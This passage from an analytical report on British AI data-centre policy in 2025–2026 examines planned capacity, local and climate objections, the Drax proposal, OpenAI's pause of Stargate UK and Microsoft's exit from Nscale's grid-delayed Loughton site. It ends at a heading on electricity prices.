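The full list of projects, including those without consent and some due as late as 2037, came to 8.1GW. That was just about enough capacity to reach 6GW by 2030, but developers would need to win many permissions in time to start building in 2027, since a big site takes about three years to build.

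Even 6GW in total would not meet DSIT's forecast, which was for AI-capable capacity. Of the existing sites, 77% were below 10MW, and many were too old to power and cool the latest chips without major work. The new AI capacity depends on a few very large sites, with 18 proposed sites accounting for 68% of the 8.1GW. Two of the largest, at Elsham in North Lincolnshire and East Havering in London, are outside the zones.

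The data are rough. Planning applications do not have to state a data centre's power, so Computer Weekly often estimated it from floor area. It found existing sites by searching energy certificates for buildings that used unusually large amounts of electricity. Computer Weekly thought its totals were probably too low.

Other counts differ mainly because they include projects at different stages. Oxford Economics' *The UK’s data centre boom* put current capacity at 2.9GW and expected another 6.2GW by 2030, which would take the total well past 6GW, but it counted projects that companies had announced. According to Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher*, the energy regulator Ofgem listed 71 data centres that had financial commitments and would together need about 20GW. Many of these will never open. Planning consent is a stricter test than either of these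 and the best guide to capacity in 2030, though developers sometimes abandon approved projects too.

A later Computer Weekly article gave almost the same totals, 1.6GW in operation and just over 8GW in planning or construction. The newest survey, *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* (Alexander, 2026), published on 31 October, found that much of the existing capacity was unused. Some of this may be old space that is unsuitable for AI, in which case Britain could have empty data centres and a shortage of AI capacity at the same time. Still, the unused capacity is a reason to ask developers who their customers are before treating each new gigawatt as urgent.

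### Local and environmental objections

The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption argues that the government designed the zones with companies and left everyone else out. Its paper *Zoned Out* (2026) examined ministers' meetings about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026 and found that 84% were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met two community groups, both after choosing their areas as zones, and no environmental organisations. The government held no national consultation, although Germany, Canada and Ireland had all held one on their data centre strategies.

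Many of the meetings would naturally be with businesses, since the programme relies on private investment, but the timing of the other meetings is harder to defend. The official guidance required letters from councils and evidence of contact with "local stakeholders", but its examples of stakeholders were business partnerships and development corporations, so an applicant could meet the requirement without consulting residents.

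Leaving residents out may also delay projects. The engineering firm Hoare Lea found an average delay of 490 days across 33 disputed applications, according to *Inadequate community engagement is slowing down data centre planning permission* (Alsop, 2026). Common complaints were poor consultation, unclear benefits for the area, design and energy use. The average delay across all projects is shorter, since the study covered only disputed cases. But a 490-day delay beginning in December 2026 would last until April 2028, too late for a site that has to start construction in 2027 to open by 2030.

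Water became a more sensitive subject after the record hot summer of 2026, and thousands of people signed a petition against a proposed data centre in Norwich. The zone guidance requires the water company to confirm in writing that it has enough water, but that does not settle whether a data centre is the best use of it during a drought.

The climate objection is more serious. The 20GW on Ofgem's list is more than half of Britain's average electricity demand in 2025, which was about 37GW. The government admitted in its plan for the 2035 climate target that growth in AI was "not factored into" its emissions projections. Ed Miliband, as energy secretary, replied that officials had included new data centres in their modelling of overall electricity demand.

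Ministers also point to clean power near the sites, and say renewables will meet Lanarkshire's needs "overwhelmingly". CITP is sceptical of such claims in general, because a company can buy as much renewable electricity over a year as it uses and still rely on gas when the wind drops. It argues that only new clean power, matched to demand hour by hour, solves the problem. The government has not required the zones to use such power.

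### Burnham's policy on new data centres

Ian Lavery, the Labour MP for Blyth and Ashington, raised these objections with the prime minister on the day Verdant published its report. His constituency includes part of the North East zone. He asked Burnham to support a moratorium until regulation had caught up, and to introduce a levy on critical infrastructure. Burnham replied, "At this point, I won't go as far as a moratorium," according to *Burnham won’t pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed* (Stan, 2026). He said communities had to see the benefits, and that a data centre could be a "magnet" for other investment.

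The Green Party in England wanted a moratorium too, and Spotlight on Corruption called for one in October. The government argued that a pause would send investment abroad and leave Britain dependent on foreign computers. This is plausible for a developer that can choose between countries, but less persuasive for a site with no customer or planning application, where a pause would delay very little.

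Burnham's alternative was to make data centres more popular with their neighbours. On 28 October, *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities* (Collins, 2026) reported that ministers might make such investment compulsory as part of a "covenant". But the Data Centre Covenant that the government published with that month's Budget only "encourages" operators to help lower electricity bills, invest in local communities, limit environmental damage, create jobs and strengthen security, according to Alexander. It therefore depends on operators' goodwill, unlike Lavery's levy, which would have raised money from all of them.

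Business rates are a more dependable way to share the gains. The Sovereign AI Leadership taskforce, which appears to be separate from the government's AI Taskforce, urged ministers in October to let councils keep more of the rates that data centres pay. EconoTimes' *UK AI Taskforce Seeks Business-Rate Incentives for Data Center Hosts* (2026) also reported a warning from Donald Campbell of Foxglove that national services could bear the cost, since money kept by one council is not available to the rest of the country.

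If anything, the government's position had hardened by November. The growth minister called data centres "essential infrastructure", and *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* (Chen, 2026) reported on 8 November that building would continue.

### The Drax plan

The largest new proposal of the autumn was for a site outside the zones. On 3 November Drax, which runs Britain's biggest power station, announced plans for an AI data centre beside the station in North Yorkshire. Drax's partners are the investment firm Brookfield and Brookfield's AI infrastructure business, Radiant. Brookfield estimated that the total cost, including chips, could exceed £20bn.

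Stan (2026), in *Drax plans a £20B AI data centre at Britain’s largest power station*, describes three phases:

- **From early 2028:** up to 100MW, with electricity from the national grid, for an initial £2.5bn. A joint venture between Brookfield and Qai, a subsidiary of Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, would provide the money.
- **2028 to 2031:** another 500MW, with electricity directly from Drax's own generators.
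- **After 2031:** further expansion, which could take the site past 1GW.

Drax has more than 1,000 acres and about 4GW of grid access, far above the minimum for a zone, so it could make a strong application. Its partners announced the project without zone status, which suggests that land and power attract developers more than the status does.

The £20bn is far from being spent. In November the first phase had no tenant, planning permission or final investment decision, and Radiant intended to find its main customers before construction began. The direct supply of 500MW also needs the government's consent, because Drax will receive a public subsidy for its electricity from April 2027 to March 2031. Officials would have to weigh the cost to consumers, energy security and sustainability.

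Sustainability will be the hardest of these to argue because Drax burns wood pellets and is, according to analysts, Britain's largest emitter of carbon dioxide. Its chief executive, Will Gardiner, said the later phases would secure the power station's future for another 50 years. That gives Drax's shareholders a reason to build the data centre, but opponents of burning wood for electricity are likely to want consent refused because of it.

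## OpenAI's paused Stargate UK project

Stargate UK was a plan to run OpenAI's models on computers in Britain. Nvidia would supply the chips, the British company Nscale would install them, and OpenAI would rent them. The companies announced the project in September 2025, and OpenAI paused it on 9 April 2026, before building had started. OpenAI cited regulation and the cost of energy. Ministers attributed the decision to a change in OpenAI's global plans, and some observers doubted that the project had ever been firm.

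### The memorandum of July 2025

On 21 July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding, which OpenAI (2025) called a "strategic partnership". Much of it was about using AI in government and business and sharing technical information with AISI, which already worked with the company.

In the short passage on infrastructure in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to look for "potential routes" to the infrastructure that Clifford's plan had called for, which "may include exploring OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones". The memorandum gives no site, sum of money, date or number of chips, and is described at the end as "voluntary, not legally binding". It also leaves future procurement decisions open, so OpenAI got no promise of government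 contracts in return.

Governments sign many memoranda like this, mostly to show that the two sides intend to keep talking, so it would be unfair to criticise this one for not being a contract. But OpenAI presented Stargate UK as a follow-up to the memorandum, and the companies' announcement of the project was hardly more binding.

### What the companies announced

The announcement came eight weeks later, on 16 September, as part of the package for President Trump's state visit. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) described the project as part of OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for governments that want domestic AI capacity. The computers would serve "specialist use cases where jurisdiction matters", such as critical public services, finance, research and national security. For example, a bank required to keep customer records in Britain could use an OpenAI model without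 sending them to an American data centre.

OpenAI's main commitment was to "explore offtake up to 8,000 GPUs in Q1 2026". The company said the number could grow to 31,000 over time.

Offtake is a customer's agreement to buy capacity that someone else builds. In a typical deal of this kind, Nscale would find a building with enough power, borrow money to buy the GPUs and rent them to OpenAI for several years. Before lending much, its lenders would want a contract signed by OpenAI, with a price and a start date. At the government's figure of £36,000 for an Nvidia H100, 8,000 GPUs would cost £288m, and few banks would lend that much if the customer was only exploring the idea. DataVita, by contrast, said it had customers under contract for every megawatt when it raised its £300m in Lanarkshire.

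OpenAI promised only to explore renting up to 8,000 GPUs, so it could have decided against renting any without breaking that promise. It gave no date for reaching 31,000.

Nscale's own announcement shows that the companies could write more firmly when they had a firmer deal. Nscale (2025) advertised an "overall commitment" of up to 58,640 GPUs in Britain, which is the sum of three separate plans:

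| Plan | GPUs | Partner | Nscale's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loughton, Essex | 23,040 | Microsoft | The companies "have entered a commitment" |
| Stargate UK | Up to 31,000 | OpenAI and Nvidia | OpenAI "will explore offtake" |
| Cloud service for AI developers | 4,600 | Nvidia | Nscale "will also deploy" |

More than half of the "overall commitment" was therefore capacity that OpenAI had only agreed to consider, and Nscale used the higher of OpenAI's two figures to reach its total.

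DSIT made the project sound even more definite. MLex's *OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale to launch AI compute project Stargate UK* (2025) reports that the department said the first 8,000 GPUs were coming "early next year". This implied delivery within a few months, although OpenAI had not ordered anything.

### The size of the project

The £31bn sometimes given as the value of Stargate UK was the total for the whole September package. Place North East's *QTS doubles down as OpenAI pauses North East data centre ambitions* correctly describes the project as part of a £31bn announcement. *Thousands of North East jobs at risk as OpenAI pulls back* (2026), by Matt Vickers, the Conservative MP for Stockton West, calls it a £31bn project. The figure is easy to confuse with the project's upper limit of 31,000 GPUs.

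Neither OpenAI nor the government gave a cost for Stargate UK. At the H100 price, 31,000 GPUs would cost about £1.1bn, or less than 4% of £31bn. The project would have cost more than that, because Nvidia's newer chips are more expensive and Nscale would also have needed buildings, cooling and power equipment.

Vickers also mentioned up to 5,000 jobs, but attributed them to the wider programme. Ministers expected about that many from the whole North East growth zone, which includes the much larger Cambois campus.

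The companies named only one site, Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside, though they expected to use several. The park already had data centres with about 35MW of capacity, according to Computer Weekly. Nscale planned 50MW for its 23,040 GPUs at Loughton, or about 2.2 kilowatts each. At that rate, Stargate UK's first 8,000 GPUs would have needed about 17MW and the full 31,000 about 67MW. The first phase might have fitted into existing buildings at Cobalt Park if they had enough free space and adequate cooling, but the full project would have needed new buildings.

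### Whether it would have been sovereign compute

OpenAI called the planned capacity "sovereign". A British company would have run the computers in Britain, under British law. But Nvidia would have made the chips, and OpenAI would have owned the models and been the main customer.

Narayan defined sovereignty for MPs on 8 July 2026, twelve days before his promotion. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he said that a sovereign country can get the critical inputs it needs and shape the technology according to its values. He accepted that Britain would not make Nvidia's chips even over several years, so it first had to secure enough of them from abroad.

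Stargate UK would have helped with the supply of chips but done less to secure access to advanced models. At the same hearing, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said the United States had delayed Britain's access to particular advanced models in recent weeks. A data centre on Tyneside could not have prevented that, because OpenAI would still have decided which models to run there, subject to American law.

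Ministers had presented the project as adding to Britain's sovereign capability, but a single American customer was able to put it on hold.

### The pause in April 2026

The first quarter of 2026 ended without any GPUs at Cobalt Park. Briefly's *OpenAI's flagship UK data centre hits the buffers*, an aggregator's summary of an early April news report, says construction had not started and OpenAI and Nscale were still negotiating commercial terms. Both companies declined to comment. If this is correct, the project was already late before OpenAI publicly mentioned energy or regulation, and it had no signed contract more than six months after the announcement.

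Politico first reported the pause, and OpenAI confirmed it in an emailed statement on 9 April. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it saw "huge potential for the UK's AI future" and would "continue to explore Stargate UK". OpenAI said it would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment in infrastructure.

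OpenAI did not name an electricity price that would be low enough or a rule that would have to change, and the words "such as" in its statement left room for other conditions. Ministers therefore could not know what would bring the project back, and nobody outside the company can tell whether its conditions have been met. The April statement also said that OpenAI was still exploring the project, using the same verb as the original announcement in September.

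### The government's reply

MPs and peers asked written questions about the pause, and ministers answered at least five between 20 and 29 April. Michael Shanks, the energy minister, was asked how electricity prices were affecting investment in data centres. In Parallel Parliament's *Electricity* (2026), he replied that the government was working to create "the right conditions" and mentioned its AI Energy Council, which brings technology companies together with the bodies that run the energy system.

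Narayan, then a junior minister, was more combative. In an answer for the UK government on 21 April, he said there had been "no change to energy pricing or the regulatory environment" since ministers announced the North East zone. He added that Cobalt Park was talking to several other possible customers and that the zones did not depend on any single investor.

His first point is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks conditions in Britain had got worse. Electricity was already expensive in September 2025, and OpenAI must have known that. But the company had said only that it would explore the project. It could have concluded after six months of work that running GPUs on Tyneside would cost too much, without any change in prices. The point is also weaker on regulation, because the government took a new position on copyright in late March. The law was the same, but a company that had expected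 it to become more favourable had reason to be disappointed.

Narayan also listed the help available to developers, including the growth zones' Delivery Unit, which DSIT had still not set up five months after announcing it.

Another MP or peer asked whether Nscale would still invest in the zone. Narayan replied for the UK government on 27 April that talks with individual companies were commercially sensitive. In an answer published the next day on how the government would prevent further withdrawals, he said that investment decisions were "a matter for private companies" and that officials were still working with OpenAI.

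Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave the government's fullest explanation on 29 April. In Parallel Parliament's *Capital Investment* (2026), she called the pause "part of a wider recalibration of its global Stargate programme" and said it did not reflect conditions specific to Britain. She cited OpenAI's plans to open a large permanent office in London and double its staff there as evidence of its continuing interest.

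The office is poor evidence that Britain is a good place to build data centres. OpenAI wants to be in London because the people it hopes to hire live there, and an office uses very little electricity. A company could reasonably want to employ researchers in Britain but run its GPUs elsewhere. Lloyd's answer also included a promise of action "to reduce energy costs and address regulatory barriers", the two problems OpenAI had named.

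### The opposition's reply

Opposition politicians agreed that the pause was bad news but gave different explanations for it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Computer Weekly that it was "laughable" to cite regulation when the rest of Europe had similar copyright issues and its own rules. He thought energy costs, wider economic risks and overstretched investment plans were more likely reasons.

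Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, took the complaint about regulation more seriously. He accused the government of "ducking" the copyright question in March and leaving everyone uncertain, and he wanted a general AI bill to give companies clear rules. In the Commons, Vickers focused on the jobs and investment that the North East might lose.

### Whether "regulation" meant copyright

Many reports said that OpenAI had paused the project partly because of British copyright rules, including The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK as energy costs and copyright rules block the path* (2026). Computer Weekly wrote that the company had concerns about regulation, "particularly in copyright".

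OpenAI's statement does not mention copyright, and the company does not appear to have said publicly that it meant copyright. Neither article quotes OpenAI making the connection. An OpenAI official may have told reporters this privately, but it is just as possible that the reporters inferred it from the timing, since the pause came about two weeks after the government's March decision.

Other readings are plausible. Quinn, in *OpenAI Pauses Plans for Stargate UK*, took "regulation" to mean Britain's unfinished rules for AI in general. It could also mean planning law or the rules on grid connections, which matter greatly to data centre developers. Lloyd's promise to deal with "regulatory barriers" came in a sentence about the growth zones, so she may have understood the word that way.

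Copyright is also a weak explanation for the pause, given the project's purpose. The British dispute is mainly about copying books, music and articles to train models. OpenAI wanted to use these GPUs to serve banks, researchers and public services with models it had already trained, probably in the United States. A stricter rule on training in Britain would not obviously stop that. Copyright might still have affected the company's general view of Britain, or its hopes of training models there later.

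### Spending before a stock market listing

Bloomberg Law linked the pause to OpenAI's finances, reporting that the company was scaling back ambitious spending plans before a public listing. Public companies must tell investors about their large long-term commitments, so they have a reason to avoid unnecessary new ones.

Bill McCluggage, the British government's deputy chief information officer from 2009 to 2012, gave Computer Weekly a similar explanation. He thought the worries about energy and copyright were "real enough" but "unlikely to be the whole story". He said OpenAI had good reason to take fewer risks ahead of a listing, at a time of rising construction costs, fragile chip supplies and doubts about how soon AI would pay for itself. He also mentioned reports of delays and disagreements at similar projects in the United States.

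Lloyd's claim that OpenAI was changing its plans worldwide has some independent support. Data Centre Review's *OpenAI puts Stargate UK on pause, cites ‘high energy costs’* reported that OpenAI had reorganised the team behind its Stargate projects in March, a month before the pause. The company planned to rent more servers from the big cloud companies and build fewer data centres of its own.

The need to economise does not fully explain the British decision, however. OpenAI would have rented the GPUs at Cobalt Park from Nscale rather than building there itself, so a company that now preferred renting might have been expected to keep the project. The saving would also have been small compared with the $500bn Stargate programme. The first 8,000 GPUs in Britain might have cost Nscale a few hundred million pounds, which OpenAI would have repaid over several years. The need to economise can explain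 why OpenAI scrutinised all its projects, but something else must have made Stargate UK less attractive than the others, and expensive electricity is an obvious candidate.

Conditions in Britain do not seem to have deterred everyone. QTS, a data centre company owned by Blackstone, responded to OpenAI's announcement by confirming that it would continue with its campus at Cambois, about ten miles from Cobalt Park. It faces the same planning system and much the same electricity market. But the two projects are not fully comparable. QTS had not built the campus, which was expected to open in 2028 according to the North East Combined Authority's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs*, so it could easily say in April 2026 that it was still committed. Developers like QTS can also pass the cost of electricity on to their tenants, whereas OpenAI would have been the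 tenant.

### Pressure on the government

McCluggage also suggested that OpenAI might be using the pause to push ministers for clearer support and policy certainty. The timing would have suited this, because the King's Speech, which sets out the bills for the next session of Parliament, was due on 13 May, and the government had just postponed a decision on copyright. OpenAI also left the project open, which gave ministers a reason to try to win it back.

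But no direct evidence supports this explanation. A company that wants a concession usually says what it wants, at least in private, and OpenAI's public statement was too vague to serve as a demand. The pause put pressure on the government, as the questions in Parliament show, but it would have done so whatever OpenAI's motive.

### Whether the project was ever firm

The best-documented explanation for the pause is that OpenAI had never decided to go ahead with the project. This is based mainly on the wording of the September 2025 announcement, and later reporting added further evidence.

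On 3 July 2026 the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site for the project before announcing it. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, summarised the findings and asked whether the government had built its programme on press releases instead of proper checks.

OpenAI was most likely still a long way from signing a contract in September 2025, though the missing visit does not prove it. A company that rents computing capacity can let its supplier choose the building, and many cloud customers never see the machines they use. But OpenAI was promising to handle sensitive work for public services and national security, and a customer with those plans would normally want to inspect the site before signing.

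Stan also mentions an earlier Guardian investigation, which found that the site chosen for a supercomputer was a scaffolding yard with no sign of construction. This site is almost certainly Loughton, where Nscale was planning its supercomputer for Microsoft under a separate agreement, though readers could easily mistake it for Cobalt Park.

No planning application had been made at Cobalt Park when OpenAI paused Stargate UK, which is further evidence against the full project. It is weaker evidence against the first phase, because Nscale might have put 8,000 GPUs into existing buildings without needing permission for a new one. That was probably the only way to meet the original date of the first quarter of 2026, since a large new data centre takes about three years to build and the companies had given themselves a little over six months. If they had been serious about that date, they would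 have needed to settle the contract and order the chips almost immediately, but they were reportedly still negotiating in early April.

The government's investment figure for the area was no firmer. In September 2025 ministers said that the North East zone could attract up to £20bn. Adding Blackstone's £10bn for Cambois probably gives the £30bn often quoted for the zone. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption made a freedom of information request about the source of the £20bn. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports DSIT's reply that it was an estimate of the additional investment required to use the site's electricity supply. EuropeanPowell, who writes about the zones on Substack, is a critic of the policy and advised on the group's report, but the explanation of the figure is DSIT's own.

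Officials had apparently started with the electricity available and worked out how much it would cost to build enough data centres to use it. This calculation shows how much a site could hold, but not whether any company intends to pay for it. EuropeanPowell adds that ten large data centres in the region, probably the buildings of the Cambois campus, had received planning permission six months before the zone existed, and that no others were planned. If so, Stargate UK was one of the few new things ministers could announce in the North East that September, which may be why they described it so confidently.

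Stargate UK was probably a real proposal that had not become a contract, though Data Centre Review wondered whether it had ever been real. Three companies put their names to it, Cobalt Park had working data centres, and OpenAI and Nscale seem to have spent months negotiating. The lack of a contract makes the other explanations easier to accept. OpenAI had signed nothing that the public knows of, so it did not need a strong reason to stop. A moderately high electricity price or a request from its finance department to cut back could have been enough.

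### The project since July 2026

As of early December, OpenAI appears to have neither restarted nor cancelled Stargate UK. Cobalt Park also does not appear to have announced a replacement from among the customers Narayan mentioned in April.

Narayan has continued to defend the wider policy. At the July hearing he called the growth zones "foundational" and said that one of the first things he did as a minister was to negotiate for 100,000 GPUs, the largest deployment in Europe. He was probably referring to Nvidia's September 2025 promise, which the government put at 120,000 GPUs. If that number included all of Nscale's planned GPUs, as seems likely, 31,000 of them depended on Stargate UK, and the total without them would be 89,000.

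OpenAI has shown one sign of renewed interest in Britain. On 8 December EconoTimes' *Amazon Leads Bids for Teesside Site* reported that OpenAI and Google had bid for a 220-acre data centre site at the former Redcar steelworks, though Amazon was the favourite. The site could have 1.4GW of power in 2029, about 20 times what all 31,000 of Stargate UK's GPUs would have needed, and 3.2GW in 2032.

If the report is right, eight months after the pause OpenAI was willing to consider a far bigger project in the same part of England, though a bid would not commit it to build and it may lose. That would make it unlikely that British regulation or energy costs had ruled the country out. OpenAI may expect both to improve by 2029, or it may think a site with more than a gigawatt of power justifies the difficulties when 8,000 GPUs on a business park did not.

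## Nscale's Loughton data centre and Microsoft's withdrawal

Microsoft, the main customer for Nscale's £2bn data centre at Loughton, in Essex, pulled out six months after OpenAI paused Stargate UK, Nscale's other large British project. Starmer had called the Loughton site the "largest UK sovereign AI data centre". Nscale owned the land and had planning permission, but the local electricity network could not supply enough power until the 2030s.

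### The plan for Loughton

Nscale is a London company that installs chips from Nvidia, one of its shareholders, in data centres and rents out the computing power. In January 2025, the month of Clifford's plan, Nscale announced that it would spend $2.5bn (£2bn) on British data centres over three years and had bought its first site, according to Digitalisation World's *AI hyperscaler, Nscale, to invest $2.5 billion*. Capacity's *Nscale to invest £2bn in UK data centres for AI computing expansion* reported a planned opening in the last quarter of 2026, with 500 construction jobs and 250 permanent ones expected.

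The £2bn was originally for several sites, including small modular data centres that Nscale planned to build during 2025. Later reports give the same figure as the cost of Loughton alone. Loughton may have become more expensive, or reporters may have mistakenly attributed Nscale's whole UK budget to its best-known site.

Nscale first planned to install up to 45,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. By September 2025, when Microsoft agreed to lease the capacity, Nscale planned to install 23,040 of the newer GB300 chips instead. The supercomputer was part of Microsoft's £22bn pledge that month.

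The expected opening then moved further and further away:

| Date | Expected opening | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Last quarter of 2026 | – |
| Spring 2026 | Second quarter of 2027 | Newer Nvidia chips |
| July 2026 | No new date | The grid connection would come too late for 2027 |
| October 2026 | The 2030s, unless Nscale finds other power | The local network lacks capacity until then |

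### The scaffolding yard

In March 2026 the Guardian investigated the money that companies had pledged for British data centres and, according to Capacity, concluded that the industry was "riddled" with "phantom investments". The Guardian found that the Loughton site was still a scaffolding yard about nine months before the supercomputer was due to open.

"Phantom" was too strong a word for Loughton. Nscale had bought the land, and the project had received outline planning approval (permission in principle, with details to follow) in 2024. Data Centre Review's *Nscale latest to face public backlash over proposed data centre* quotes the company as saying it was investigating the site and expected to start construction in the second quarter of 2026. But Nscale had allowed only one year for building, which usually takes three, so Loughton would probably have opened late even with a grid connection.

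Nscale also faced opposition from Loughton Town Council, which objected that the revised design was 50% larger and would need more cooling and energy. The council wanted a completely new planning application and, as Eastern Eye reported, proof that the data centre would not raise residents' bills. It could only object, because Epping Forest District Council makes the decision. Nscale had planning permission by July, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay*, but it is not clear whether this covered the larger design.

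### How much power the site had

Nscale needed 50MW for the first phase and wanted up to 90MW, roughly what 315,000 homes use. The two power figures may partly measure different things, because 50MW of computers could need about 83MW with cooling included.

The site had nothing like this much power available. In January 2025 Nscale described it as "equipped to support 50MW", but the phrase more likely described what the site could hold once the network supplied it. *Nscale's £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (Pratty, 2026) reported that the site was still waiting for its 90MW connection in July 2026. If Nscale had already had 50MW, it could have gone ahead with at least part of the first phase. The existing supply is probably small, since a scaffolding yard does not need much power, but nobody seems to have published its size.

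*Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Nscale's power connection was due by the end of 2026. In July the Telegraph revealed that it would not arrive in time for the 2027 opening, and on 3 October *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the wait would last for years.

UK Power Networks, which runs the local network, does not appear to have explained the delay publicly. InternetUA's *Запуск найбільшого ШІ-центру Британії відклали щонайменше до 2030 року* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechRadar's reporting, says the company told Nscale that it could not provide the required power until the early 2030s. National Grid, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, told the Guardian that it was working with the system operator, local networks and customers to speed up connections where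 possible. It gave no earlier date for Loughton.

### Why nobody settled the power first

Nscale has not explained why it announced the project without a secure supply. It may have thought a connection date was enough, but such a date depends on the network having room, and demand was rising very quickly. Ingham reports that the demand covered by networks' contracted offers rose from 41GW in November 2024 to 125GW in June 2025, and that data centres made up at least 80GW of the total. The end of 2026 may have looked realistic when Nscale bought the site early in that surge. By the time Microsoft joined the project in September 2025, the companies had good reason to check the date again.

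The larger design may have made the problem worse if Nscale needed more power than it first requested. But the available reports do not show whether the change affected its place in the queue.

The government could also have asked for evidence that the site would have power. AI Growth Zone applicants must provide this, but Loughton was far too small to be a zone, so Nscale never had to. Ministers included the project in the September 2025 package anyway. Asking for a letter from the grid operator would have taken very little effort, and might have led them to announce Loughton with a warning about the grid connection or to leave it out.

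### Microsoft's withdrawal

The Telegraph reported on 18 October 2026 that Microsoft had left the project. The newspaper gave no reason for the decision, according to Dina's *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (2026). Microsoft confirmed its withdrawal the next day. Its spokesperson said that "this decision relates to a single site" and that the company remained "committed to our partnership with Nscale", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026).

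Nscale blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue", which it said had no effect on its other contracts. It promised to continue with Loughton and to look for other power sources and other British sites.

The grid is by far the most likely reason for Microsoft's withdrawal, although Microsoft did not publicly blame it. Patrizio (2026) wrote in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* that the wait for electricity had made Microsoft's original schedule unworkable. Microsoft was not abandoning Nscale or running short of money for data centres. Nscale's prospectus for its stock market listing disclosed agreements with Microsoft worth $44bn, running until 2033, and the two companies still work together in Norway, Portugal and the United States. A person familiar with the matter told the news agency AFP that Loughton was only a small part of these agreements.

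Nscale has been late elsewhere too. Dina cites a Bloomberg report that Nscale's flagship Norwegian site was six months behind schedule, with only 6.4MW of a planned 30MW running. Microsoft might have tolerated a six-month delay at Loughton, but it would have had to wait until at least 2030 for grid power.

A government response to the withdrawal is harder to find. Ministers kept their general position, and in early November they were still saying that data centre construction would continue. Narayan had replied to OpenAI in April that conditions had not changed, but that reply would not have applied to Loughton, where the connection date had moved by several years.

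The loss is larger for Britain than for Microsoft. Loughton and Stargate UK together made up 92% of the GPUs that Nscale advertised for the country in September 2025, and probably 45% of the larger number that Nvidia promised. Microsoft could still put the chips somewhere else in Britain, but it does not appear to have said it will.

### Loughton and Stargate UK compared

| | Stargate UK | Loughton |
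|---|---|---|
| Contract | None publicly known; OpenAI promised to "explore offtake" | Microsoft agreed to lease capacity, then ended the agreement |
| Site and planning permission | Existing data centres at Cobalt Park, but no application for a new one | Nscale owned the site and had outline approval from 2024 |
| What stopped it | OpenAI paused it, citing regulation and energy costs | The network could not supply the site until the 2030s, and Microsoft left |

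Loughton was the firmer project on the first two points, but it got no closer to opening. The companies have not published their agreement, so it is unclear how firmly it committed Microsoft or whether Microsoft paid to leave. Contracts for computing capacity usually set a delivery date, and the customer can often withdraw if the supplier misses it. If this agreement had those terms, Nscale could rely on it only as long as Nscale could get the power.

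The two cases also point to different problems with electricity. OpenAI complained about its cost, which a subsidy might have addressed. Neither Microsoft nor Nscale mentioned price or regulation in their October statements. The network could not deliver enough electricity to Loughton, so a lower price would not have helped.

### What Nscale plans now

Nscale's main alternative is to generate electricity at Loughton. By July it was in talks with Bloom Energy, a Californian company whose fuel cells produce electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. According to BTW Media, Nscale was considering using them until the site is connected to the grid. Data Centre Review's *Nscale’s £2bn Essex data centre hit by grid delays* (2026) mentions that Bloom has already installed its fuel cells at a data centre in Manchester.

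Fuel cells could let the site open years earlier, but they emit carbon dioxide when they run on natural gas. Nscale promised in 2025 that its British data centres would use clean energy, so running on gas would give residents who objected to the larger design another reason to object. In October, three months after the talks became public, the company was still "exploring" other sources of power.

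Nscale also plans to build AI data centres with BT, the telecoms company, at three existing BT sites, according to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*. These sites should already have some power, which may be an advantage over the scaffolding yard at Loughton, but AI chips could need much more than the current connections provide.

Loughton was held back by its power supply rather than by funding. Nscale had raised just over $4.9bn in little more than a year, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. This included a $1.4bn loan secured against its GPUs (Nscale, 2026) and the $2bn funding round of March 2026, which valued the company at $14.6bn. Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister, joined the board at the same time. In July, The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch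 on* described the bottleneck as "physical, not financial".

By November the company's finances looked more stretched. Its debt had risen from $137.4m at the end of June to $5.5bn at the end of September, according to an updated prospectus that Nscale filed on 12 November, before its planned listing in New York (Dina, 2026, *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*). It had lost $1.69bn in nine months, on revenue of $307.5m, and warned investors that it would "require additional capital".

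Nscale also had $105.8bn of contracts, but only $6.4bn were active. To earn the rest, it has to finish a lot of construction, most of it for two customers. The largest is Anthropic, whose contract is worth up to about $44.6bn and requires a campus that needs at least another $30bn. Nscale also depends on Nvidia, which committed $2bn to its latest financing. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on the day of the filing, and The Information reported that investors expected Nvidia to make fewer deals as a result.

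Nscale can probably still afford Loughton, but it has little reason to put the project first. The company does not appear to have announced a new tenant or power source by early December, and it will be able to borrow much more easily for a campus that Anthropic has already agreed to use.

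## Electricity prices and grid connections

High electricity prices can hold back a data centre, which was OpenAI's complaint about Britain, and so can a network that is unable to deliver enough power, as at Loughton. British electricity is expensive by international standards, which matters to a company that can run its chips elsewhere. But slow grid connections have probably done more damage, because a site cannot open without power.

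### What British businesses pay

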